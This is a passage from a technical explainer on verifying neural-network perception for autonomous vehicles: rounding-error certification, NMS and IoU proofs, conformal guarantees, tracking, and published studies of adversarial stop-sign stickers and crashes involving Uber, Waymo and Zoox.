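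Murray uses this bound to extend *Lipschitz-based certification*. The original method computes a constant $L$, which limits how fast the lead of the correct class can change as the image changes. If the lead at $x$ exceeds $L\epsilon$, no image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ can have a different class. The deployed network has no such constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed step however close two images are. Murray therefore keeps the $L$ of the abstract network and subtracts the rounding errors separately:

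$$\hat m(x)-L\epsilon-(E_x+E_{\text{ball}})>0.$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the lead that the deployed network computes, $E_x$ bounds the rounding error in that lead, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the rounding error in the lead at any other image in the ball. With a lead of 0.8, an $L\epsilon$ of 0.5 and error bounds of 0.1 each, the left side is 0.1 and the certificate is valid. The method calculates the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives by a limited factor and adds its own rounding error. The method also checks that no number in the network can overflow.

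The stricter test certifies fewer images. Engineers can recover some of the lost certifications before deployment by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit values.

| Test images | Certified in real arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit execution | The same, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
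| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-ByClass) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27.2 percentage points, while the EMNIST-ByClass network, which has the same architecture, loses only 1.2. Murray attributes the difference to the task, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network and CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the certified radius. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's method certifies nothing. At 32 bits on CIFAR-10, it keeps 76.6% of the verified robust accuracy it reached in real arithmetic. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution, keeps 7.3%, even in a version that undercounts the rounding.

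Murray's method rejected every false certificate from his earlier searches and certified nothing on the networks with the added million, so it covers the kind of manipulation that the original certifier missed. It takes a few milliseconds per image. But the implementation handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the bound doesn't cover Winograd convolutions, which replace the sum of products with different arithmetic. The method also doesn't yet cover fused operations or special-purpose accelerators. Murray ran his networks in a simple single-threaded program because TensorFlow's 32-bit code replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which can break the method's assumptions.

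### Verifying the C code

Engineers can also try to verify the program itself. General-purpose software verifiers take C code and a condition that must always hold, and they model each floating-point operation bit by bit. The C source specifies the order of the additions, so that order is known as long as the compiler preserves it.

An example from Manino and colleagues shows the kind of fault these tools can find. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows. For $x=15$ it gives 15/16, or 0.9375. For $x=15.00000286$, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but the computer rounds it up to the next 32-bit number, 16.00000381. The larger denominator lowers the result to 0.93749994. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing therefore does not hold for the 32-bit program. The drop is far too small to matter by itself, but only an analysis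 of the whole program can establish whether later layers amplify it.

Manino and colleagues assembled *NeuroCodeBench 2.0* to test how well software verifiers handle such code. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half satisfy their condition and half violate it. The researchers established most answers in advance, either by construction or by trying every possible 32-bit input, but for programs taken from the competition they relied partly on the verdicts of real-arithmetic verifiers. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier returned the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest.

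| Programs | Number | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small artificial networks (four groups) | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Networks trained for control tasks | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probabilities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the errors were false alarms. Only one tool, PeSCo, declared faulty programs safe, which it did ten times. CBMC had the most correct verdicts, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones.

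Many false alarms arose because C programs call functions such as the exponential from a standard library, and the verifiers had no exact definition of what those functions return. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, nearly all of the incorrect verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs disappeared. But the same change made CPAChecker and PeSCo return many more verdicts, most of them wrong.

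Network size is a harder limit. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems about one family of artificial networks, and ten of the 16 concerned networks with layers only four neurons wide. Progress has been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 of the 912 programs, the 2025 version 231 with ten errors, and the 2026 version 114 with no errors. Software verification may therefore suit individual layers or very small controllers, but it is far from handling a camera-based detector. The detectors that Autoware runs through TensorRT also don't exist as plain C programs that these tools could read.

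### Compilers and code generators

A proof about C code or an ONNX file also assumes that the compiler or runtime translates it correctly. The ONNX Runtime optimization that resized images incorrectly violated this assumption. Unlike rounding errors, the errors caused by such bugs can't be bounded by a formula, so a large margin doesn't protect against them.

It can even be unclear what counts as a bug. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX does not formally define its operations. Its documentation describes convolution only as an operator that takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". Conversion into ONNX is also often manual and unverified. Cordeiro and colleagues consider testing more effective than software verification for such code at present.

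Bounds on rounding error could make tests of the compiled network more precise. Engineers usually compare its output with that of a reference program and accept differences below a tolerance they choose by judgement. If rounding can change a score by at most 0.001, a larger difference from the exact result must have another cause.

Verified code generation would remove part of the need for testing, but only parts of it exist so far. The CORE-MATH library provides mathematical functions based on formally verified algorithms. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the C source prescribes, but it doesn't generate code for graphics processors. Neither covers the step from the trained network to C, for which Manino and colleagues used the unverified converters onnx2c and keras2c. Verification tools can also depend on unverified code. Murray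 checked his theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

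## What can be proved about an object detector after its boxes are filtered?

If a classifier scores the correct class well above the others, small changes in the scores don't change its prediction, whether they come from sensor noise, quantization or rounding. An object detector returns a list of boxes of any length, each with a class, a position and a score, so it has no single label whose margin could be checked. It can miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there or put the box in the wrong place, and each error needs its own specification. Most proofs also leave out the post-processing applied to the list before the rest of the car receives it.

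### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

The detector in the verification competition's YOLO benchmark returns 845 candidate boxes, each described by 25 numbers: four for its position, one confidence score and 20 class scores. Software first *decodes* the position into coordinates, which can enlarge errors. For example, the lidar detector in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) outputs the logarithm of a vehicle's length, so an error of 0.02 in that output changes the length by about 5%. The software then drops boxes whose scores are below a threshold.

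Several of the remaining boxes usually describe the same object. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, trace this to training, in which engineers usually assign many candidates to each object because objects are rare compared with background. NMS then removes the duplicates:

1. Sort the boxes of one class by score.
2. Move the highest-scoring box to the output list.
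3. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box is at least $t$ (0.7 by default in Autoware's camera detector).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes remain.

Suppose boxes A and B both show the same pedestrian, with scores of 0.81 and 0.80. Both are 70 pixels tall and equally wide, but B is 4 pixels lower. Their IoU is 66/74, or 0.89, so NMS keeps A and deletes B. If noise lowers A's score by 0.006 and raises B's by 0.006, NMS keeps B instead. The pedestrian's reported position then drops by 4 pixels, although neither box has moved. If the 60-degree camera described earlier is 1.4 metres above a flat road, and the lower edge of A is 58 pixels below the horizon, software that estimates distance from the lower edge would change its estimate from 40 metres to 37.5, unless a tracker smooths out the jump. When two scores are almost equal, an arbitrarily small change in them can cause such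 a jump, so NMS, like rounding, has no finite factor $K$.

The order of the scores can even change the number of objects detected. Take three boxes of equal size, each shifted sideways from the last by 15% of their width. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.74, and the outer two have an IoU of 0.54. If the middle box has the highest score, the filter deletes the other two and one object remains. If the left box has the highest score, the filter deletes only the middle one and two objects remain. When two pedestrians walk close together, a tiny change in score could determine whether the car detects one or both.

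Soft-NMS, a common variant, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. In one setting it multiplies each score by $e^{-2\,\mathrm{IoU}^2}$, which reduces B's score from 0.80 to 0.16, below Autoware's threshold of 0.35. After a swap, A's score would fall below the threshold instead, so the jump remains. Some detectors learn to produce one box per object and don't need NMS, but in 2023 Gilg and colleagues described them as much slower to train and less accurate than comparable detectors with NMS.

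### Which proofs survive NMS?

Standard NMS only deletes boxes, so it cannot create a false object. If a verifier proves that no candidate on an empty road reaches the score threshold, the result also holds after NMS.

A proof that the detector finds an object survives in a weaker form. Suppose that on every image in the verified set, some box $B$ has the right class, a sufficient score and a known IoU with the true box $T$. NMS deletes $B$ only if it keeps a box $S$ of the same class that scores at least as high and has an IoU of at least $t$ with $B$. The quantity $1-\mathrm{IoU}$ obeys the triangle inequality, like an ordinary distance, so

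$$\mathrm{IoU}(S,T)\ \ge\ \mathrm{IoU}(B,T)+t-1 .$$

If $B$ has an IoU of 0.8 with the pedestrian's true box and $t$ is 0.7, the box that NMS keeps has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Even if $B$ matches the true box exactly, the guaranteed IoU is only 0.7. If the software runs NMS across all classes together, $S$ may have a different class from $B$, and the pedestrian could be reported as a pole.

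The competition's YOLO property requires one correct box with a sufficient score. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved it for 66 of 72 problems, and no tool found a counterexample. But Ladner and colleagues describe no minimum IoU for that box, so its position after NMS is still unproved. The YOLO benchmark's images are also tiny. A Collins Aerospace benchmark in the same competition has 1.2 million inputs, close to the 1.75 million of TIER IV's detector, and four tools found counterexamples for all six of its problems. These results show that tools can find failures at that size, but they aren't evidence that tools can prove properties there.

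Cheng also points out that a planner needs a box that contains the whole vehicle, but NMS may delete the only box proved to contain it. He therefore replaces NMS with *non-max-inclusion*, which groups overlapping boxes in the same way but reports the smallest box that contains the entire group. Boxes A and B then give one box 74 pixels tall, whichever scores higher. Two close pedestrians may still become one large box, but that box covers both of them. However, the larger boxes make the car treat some free space as occupied.

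A verifier could also analyse NMS directly. For each pair of boxes, it would have to establish which one scores higher and whether their IoU reaches the limit, and 845 candidates form 356,590 pairs. Score bounds settle many of these pairs, since a box that scores at most 0.65 cannot delete one that scores at least 0.79. Pairs like A and B remain undecided, and each undecided pair can double the number of cases to check. *LipSSD* (2026) describes existing formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

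### Bounding the overlap with a runway

IoU is hard to verify even for a single box because it is a ratio of areas, while most verifiers work with linear conditions. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) address this in *Verification for Object Detection* with a method called VerifIoU or IBP IoU. Their example is an aircraft on its landing approach. One network draws a box around the runway, a second finds the runway's corners inside that box, and software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners.

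VerifIoU checks the first network. Let $b(s)$ be its highest-scoring box for image $s$, $b_{gt}$ the true box, and $\Omega$ the set of images that a perturbation can produce. The *single-box property* is

$$\min_{s\in\Omega}\ \mathrm{IoU}\big(b(s),b_{gt}\big)\ \ge\ t_{\text{box}} .$$

An existing verifier calculates a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. VerifIoU then turns these ranges into a lower bound on the IoU, using one of two schemes. The naive scheme applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. The exact scheme uses the fact that IoU never rises when one side of the predicted box moves away from the corresponding side of the true box. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every side at one end of its range, so at most 16 boxes need checking. If the ranges allow opposite sides to meet or cross, the bound is zero.

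For example, suppose the true box is 10 by 10 and each predicted side may be off by 1. The worst predicted box is 8 by 8 and lies inside the true one, so the IoU is 64/100, or 0.64. A 12 by 12 box around the true one gives 100/144, or 0.69. The naive scheme combines the smallest possible intersection, 64, with the largest possible union, 100 + 144 − 64 = 180, and gets 0.36. No single box could produce this result, because it would have to be both 8 by 8 and 12 by 12. The naive scheme therefore cannot prove that the network meets an IoU threshold of 0.5, even though it does.

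Cohen and colleagues found the same difference in experiments with synthetic 256 × 256-pixel images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport. They tested independent noise at every pixel, a uniform change in brightness and a change in contrast. The table gives the share of boxes for which they proved an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Perturbation | Size | Naive scheme | Exact scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
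| Pixel noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Pixel noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

These figures come from runs that used CROWN to find the coordinate ranges. When plain interval arithmetic was used instead, neither scheme proved the property for any box, so tight bounds on the network matter as much as tight bounds on the IoU.

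The noise levels are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.0008 is a fifth of a grey level, too little to turn one 8-bit image into another. The brightness changes, at one to two grey levels, are closer to what a camera could record. The network has about 17 million weights, almost all in one layer, but it is much simpler than a normal detector. It always outputs exactly one box, with no score, so its output cannot indicate that the runway is absent. NMS also has nothing to filter, and Cohen and colleagues left it for future work.

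They also made a rough estimate for the two networks together by taking the smaller of two noise limits. The first network kept every tested box above the threshold for noise up to 0.0002, while published results for a corner-finding network gave full certification only up to 0.00000001. But when the first network's box moves, the second network receives a different crop of the image, and a proof about pixel noise doesn't cover that change.

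### Guarantees that treat the detector as a black box

*Median smoothing* avoids analysing NMS. *LipSSD* describes it as a variant of randomized smoothing that bounds both the coordinates and the classes of boxes. The program matches boxes across noisy copies of an image and reports the median of each coordinate, rather than taking a majority answer. If the perturbation's size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is at most half the standard deviation of the added noise, each coordinate's median for the perturbed image lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of its values over noisy copies of the original image.

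In the example of the two pedestrian boxes, the lower edge is 58 pixels below the horizon when the filter keeps box A and 62 when it keeps box B. If it keeps B in 20% of the noisy copies, both percentiles are 58, so the reported edge cannot move. If it keeps B in 40%, the percentiles are 58 and 62, so the edge could still jump. In practice the percentiles are estimates, so the guarantee is statistical. The method is also slow. At 11 milliseconds per run, as in TIER IV's example, 1,000 copies would take 11 seconds if processed one after another.

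*Conformal* methods give a different guarantee, about average error on new images. In the version called conformal risk control, engineers run the detector on $n$ labelled images and adjust the score threshold until the average share of missed objects, $\hat R$, satisfies

$$\frac{n\hat R+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

With 999 labelled images and a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, the average share of objects missed in those images must be at most 4.9%. The expected share missed in a new image is then at most 5%, provided the image comes from the same source. This limit applies only to the average across all conditions. If a tenth of the images show night scenes, the detector could miss 40% of objects at night and 1% by day and still meet the limit.

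*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares conformal methods by what they calibrate. One method, for railway signals, fixes the score threshold at 0.3 and enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the signals. It has no box to enlarge when the detector finds nothing in an image, and two of the three detectors tested could not meet the limit. SeqCRC also calibrates the score threshold, so its guarantee includes missed objects. A third method limits the share of missed nodules in lung scans and also reports the resulting false alarms. The false-alarm figures matter because a detector can avoid most misses by reporting every candidate.

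*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) applies a related method to YOLOv11n, a current small detector, on 3,205 photographs with pedestrians, vehicles or traffic facilities. The method outputs a calibrated number of top-ranked boxes so that they include a given object with a chosen probability. The experiment excludes objects that cover less than 0.1% of the image, a threshold that would exclude a pedestrian 70 pixels tall and 30 wide in TIER IV's 1920 × 1280 frame.

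| Method | Guarantee | Missed objects | False objects | Box position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's YOLO benchmark | proof before NMS | rules out a complete miss | no | no minimum IoU |
| VerifIoU | proof for one box | only through a low IoU | no | yes |
| Cheng | proof for training examples | yes, near the car | not a safety requirement | yes |
| Median smoothing | statistical, for bounded perturbations | no, if missed without perturbation | no, if present without perturbation | yes |
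| Railway signals | average | not in images without boxes | no | yes |
| SeqCRC | average | yes | no | yes |
| Lung nodules | average | yes | measured, without a limit | no |
| YOLOv11n experiment | probability per object | yes, above a minimum size | no | through the included boxes |

### How accurate does the box have to be?

The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 does not come from a safety requirement. Cohen and colleagues leave open which threshold a landing system needs and at what distance from the runway it should apply.

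For a car, one can derive an IoU threshold from the planner's safety buffer. Suppose the boxes show objects from above and the planner keeps a distance $b$ from each box. If a predicted box leaves out a strip of length $x$ at one end of an object of length $L$, the IoU is at most $1-x/L$. To ensure that $x$ never exceeds $b$, the threshold must be at least $1-b/L$. With a buffer of 0.3 metres, the threshold is 0.40 for a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide, 0.83 across a car 1.8 metres wide and 0.93 along a car 4.5 metres long. A threshold of 0.5 would let the box leave out 2.25 metres, half the car's length. With Autoware's default limit, the highest IoU that the NMS formula can guarantee is 0.7, even for a perfect raw box, so it cannot establish either threshold for the car.

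Cheng derives the requirement in metres instead. He defines a *critical area* near the car, based for instance on its braking ability, and requires the detector to find every vehicle there. In his specification for automated driving, false objects don't count as a safety problem. For driver-assistance systems, he considers avoiding false objects more important than avoiding missed vehicles, because the driver can respond to a missed vehicle, while unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

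The detector may be wrong about a vehicle's centre, direction and size by fixed tolerances, and a lemma gives the buffer that makes up for these errors. Let $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$ be the tolerances for the centre, $\kappa$ the largest error in direction, $w$ the predicted width, and $W$ and $L$ the largest true width and length that the tolerances allow. The buffer on each flank must exceed

$$\sqrt{\delta_x^2+\delta_y^2}+\tfrac12\max_{0\le a\le\kappa}\big(W\cos a+L\sin a-w\big).$$

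For a car predicted to be 4.5 by 1.8 metres, with tolerances of 0.2 metres in each direction, 10 degrees in heading and 5% in size, the buffer is about 0.7 metres on each side. The enlarged box is 3.2 metres wide, nearly the width of a lane. A planner with a buffer of 0.3 metres would need a more accurate detector, since the heading error alone requires 0.38 metres.

The guarantee applies to labelled training examples for which the detector stays within all the tolerances. A second version of Cheng's training method extends the guarantee to nearby inputs, but defines "nearby" by the values inside the network. To apply this extended guarantee to a real lidar scan, engineers would still have to show how far missing or displaced laser returns can change those values.

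## How does tracking over time change the effect of a single-frame error?

A car's camera may deliver 20 frames a second, and the tracker follows each object from frame to frame to build a *track*. The planner acts on these tracks rather than on the boxes from any single frame. A missing or misplaced box in one frame may therefore have no effect on the car, or it may distort a track for some time afterwards.

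### From boxes to tracks

A typical tracker stores a position, a velocity and an identity for each object. With every new frame it goes through these steps:

1. **Predict.** Move each stored object forward by its velocity multiplied by the time since the last frame.
2. **Associate.** Match the new boxes to the predicted positions, for instance by IoU, and reject pairs that are too far apart.
3. **Update.** Move each matched object part of the way from its predicted position towards the new box, and correct its velocity.
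4. **Confirm.** Start a tentative track for each unmatched box, and pass it to the planner only after several hits, such as three in a row.
5. **Delete.** Remove a track after several misses, such as five in a row.

A *Kalman filter*, a common method for the predict and update steps, moves the predicted position toward the new box by a fraction $P/(P+R)$ of the difference between them, where $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the new box. If $P = 0.25$ and $R = 1$, the fraction is 0.2.

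In the earlier example of two overlapping pedestrian boxes, a tiny change in score made NMS switch boxes, and the estimated distance fell from 40 metres to 37.5. If the filter applies a fraction of 0.2 of that change to the track's position, the track moves by only 0.5 metres in that frame. But a jump of 2.5 metres in a twentieth of a second corresponds to a speed of 50 metres per second. If the filter adds only 2% of that speed to its velocity estimate, the pedestrian seems to approach 1 metre per second faster, and this error lasts beyond the frame that caused it.

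The confirm and delete rules filter out many brief errors. A false box that appears in one frame never reaches the planner, and one missed box does not delete a confirmed track. The rules also add a delay. Waiting for two more hits takes 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

### Stop signs in simulation

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these later stages change the effect of attacks on stop signs. The researchers printed signs with stickers designed to hide them from detectors, filmed them from 45 metres to 4, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign's box at random, as often as the detector had missed the sign at that distance. They fed the remaining boxes through a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner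 from Baidu's Apollo driving system and openpilot's speed controller.

The simulated car never crossed the stop line under any of the five attacks, in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, even though one attack had a per-frame success rate of 71.2%. Missed detections often occur too far from the stop sign to matter. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and one of the attacked detectors still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The car spends about seven frames in that range at 20 frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven is below one in ten million.

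The 71.2% figure also overstates the stickers' effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector found almost nothing beyond 20 metres even when the sign was clean. The clean sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, was 66.4%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

A better-designed attack can still work. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the stickers to account for braking distance and the sign's apparent size, the rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

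### Tests on commercial cars

Several of the same researchers later tested commercially available cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers used three published hiding attacks and designed each against two publicly available detectors, since they had no access to the cars' own networks. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

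An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Those papers counted individual frames and attacked different networks, so the later software isn't the only possible reason for the drop.

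Wang and colleagues then tested whether the cars' software stored signs it had detected. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and drove the car past where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker deletes an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. The researchers infer that these cars store a detected sign's type and location until they have passed it, a behavior they call *spatial memorization*.

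| Car and function | Sign memory | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

The researchers suggest that this memory may be a major reason the attacks failed, but the table gives only weak support for this. The one car without a memory resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against a function with a memory. The failed attacks may simply have transferred badly to networks they were not designed for.

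The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in sunshine. At that speed a car takes 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, rather than 2.7 seconds at 25 mph, so it had far more chances to detect the sign than it would on a road. Three runs is also a small sample, since an attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about 5% of the time.

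### Hiding a sign and creating one

Sign memory affects hiding attacks and false signs in opposite ways. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. If there are $n$ such moments, and the outcomes are independent with success probability $p$ at each, then

$$P(\text{sign hidden})=p^n,\qquad P(\text{false sign})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

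If a car captures 20 frames on each approach and a detection in any one of them enters the memory, stickers that hide a sign in 90% of frames hide it from the car on only $0.9^{20}=12\%$ of approaches. To hide the sign on half of approaches, an attack would have to work in 96.6% of frames. A poster that the detector mistakes for a sign in 10% of frames, however, creates a false sign on $1-0.9^{20}=88\%$ of approaches.

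Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning with success rates that vary with distance. If the car can first detect the sign from a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a detection, the number of moments is $d/(vt)$. When they applied this to the three hiding attacks, this time against the networks the attacks were designed for, the average per-frame success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% fell to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2% with sign memory. The second attack also has a version that creates false signs. Its per-frame success rate was about a third of the hiding version's, but with sign memory it succeeded 87.6% of the time.

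These estimates depend heavily on $t$, which only the manufacturers know. The tests show only that $t$ is at most one second. For a sign visible from 30 metres at 25 mph and hidden in 90% of frames, a $t$ of one second gives 2.7 moments and a 75% chance that the sign stays hidden. A $t$ of 0.05 seconds, or one frame, gives 54 moments and a 0.3% chance. The published percentages are averages over this range.

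### Frames that fail together

Real frames are not independent. Consecutive frames show the same sign with the same stickers, in the same light and from almost the same angle, so a detector that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. In the extreme case, the stickers fool the detector in every frame on 90% of approaches and in no frame on the other 10%. The per-frame failure rate is still 90%, but the sign stays hidden on 90% of approaches, compared with 12% if frames were independent.

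If we know only that a sign has a 90% chance of being hidden in each of 20 frames, the chance that it is hidden in all 20 can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. If a false sign has a 10% chance of appearing in each frame, the chance that it appears in at least one can be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The simulated stop-sign tests deleted boxes independently within each distance range, which makes long runs of misses rarer than they may be on a real road.

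Results from real cars suggest strong dependence. Each of the 30 combinations in the commercial tests gave the same result in all three runs. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) found similar consistency in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, when they drove a commercial car around a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of their printed speed-limit signs fooled the car, and those did so in almost every lap, at different speeds and in different light.

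The 40% is not comparable with the 6.67% from the later tests. Morgulis and colleagues started with about 1,500 designs, showed them on a television screen to a camera and a second classifier, and printed only a selection of the best. They also wanted the car to read the wrong speed limit, so they counted an ignored sign as a failure, whereas the later tests would have counted it as a success. They did count as successes a few cases in which the sign recognition froze for about a minute.

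If the software keeps its first reading of a sign, an attack meant to make it misread the sign has to work at the greatest distance from which the software reads it. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work just before the car passes the sign.

### When tracking makes an error worse

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the software had tracked her until the impact. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

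| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
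| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Estimating velocity takes at least two positions, and the estimate is poor if they are close together in time. If each position may be off by 0.1 metres, two positions 0.1 seconds apart can give a speed that is wrong by 2 metres per second, which is more than walking pace. If they are two seconds apart, the possible error falls to 0.1 metres per second. The software repeatedly discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it lost the information that she was crossing the road. When a classification lasted long enough for a new prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

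The late prediction left too little time to stop. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.7 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would have reached her. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and relied on the human operator to respond to real emergencies. After the delay, the software slowed the car only gradually, because it was designed not to brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid. The operator had been looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity,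 and criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

Given the software's limits on braking, discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions did more harm than delaying the braking. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. It also gradually removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision.

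### Errors that persist

Tracking can average out errors that change from frame to frame, but it does not remove an error that stays the same. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup while it was still being towed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (NHTSA, 2024), which Waymo submitted, describes a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo (2024) attributed it to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. More frames would not have corrected this error, because every frame showed the same unusual arrangement. The second collision also shows that cars with the same software can fail in the same way, so their failures are not independent.

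Zoox, which operates driverless taxis, recalled its software twice in spring 2025 for related problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* concerns how Zoox cars respond to other vehicles that creep out of driveways and then stop. At speeds above 40 mph, a Zoox car could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what such a vehicle would do and be unable to avoid hitting it. NHTSA counted 270 affected units.

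In the other recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox car that had stopped or nearly stopped next to a person lying on the ground could, in rare cases, lose track of the person and drive on. Remembering the person until the car had passed, as the commercial cars do with signs, would keep the tracker from losing them, but the car would then keep waiting even after the person had moved away.

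NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* describes how an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke in June 2026, then braked hard and stopped. Smoke can degrade many frames in a row, which leaves a tracker with little reliable information to carry forward.

### Can a proof cover several frames?

Most of the proofs described so far concern one input at a time. H²V, the method Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed for larger networks, also handles networks that take video as input, so its results can cover several frames together. But separate code usually matches boxes to tracks and counts hits and misses, and a proof about such a network doesn't cover that code.

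The counting rules are simple enough to combine with single-frame proofs by hand. If a tracker deletes an object after five misses in a row, one guaranteed detection in every five consecutive frames keeps the track alive, as long as the tracker matches the box to the right object. If it confirms an object after three hits in a row, a proof that the detector reports nothing at a location in at least one of every three consecutive frames rules out a confirmed false object there. If the system stores a sign after a single detection, proving that the sign is detected in one frame of each approach rules out a hidden sign, but ruling out a false sign requires a proof for every frame. These proofs apply only to frames in the verified sets, and this condition is difficult to meet when the sets are as small as the ones described earlier.

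Once the matches between boxes and tracks are fixed, the update step in a standard Kalman filter is linear, because the fraction by which a position moves towards a new box depends on the variances and on which frames had a match, but not on where the boxes were. A verifier can therefore represent the update exactly. Association is harder, because a small movement of a box can change which track it matches. Five boxes and five tracks allow 120 complete matchings, plus those that leave some boxes unmatched.

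Requiring the software to keep tracking an object would not have been enough in Tempe, where the software never lost the pedestrian. A useful specification would also have to limit the error in the predicted path, or at least require the software to keep using an object's stored positions and velocity when its classification changes. The latter requirement concerns code with no neural network in it, so a conventional software verifier might be able to check it.

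## Can verified controller networks still steer an aircraft into a collision?

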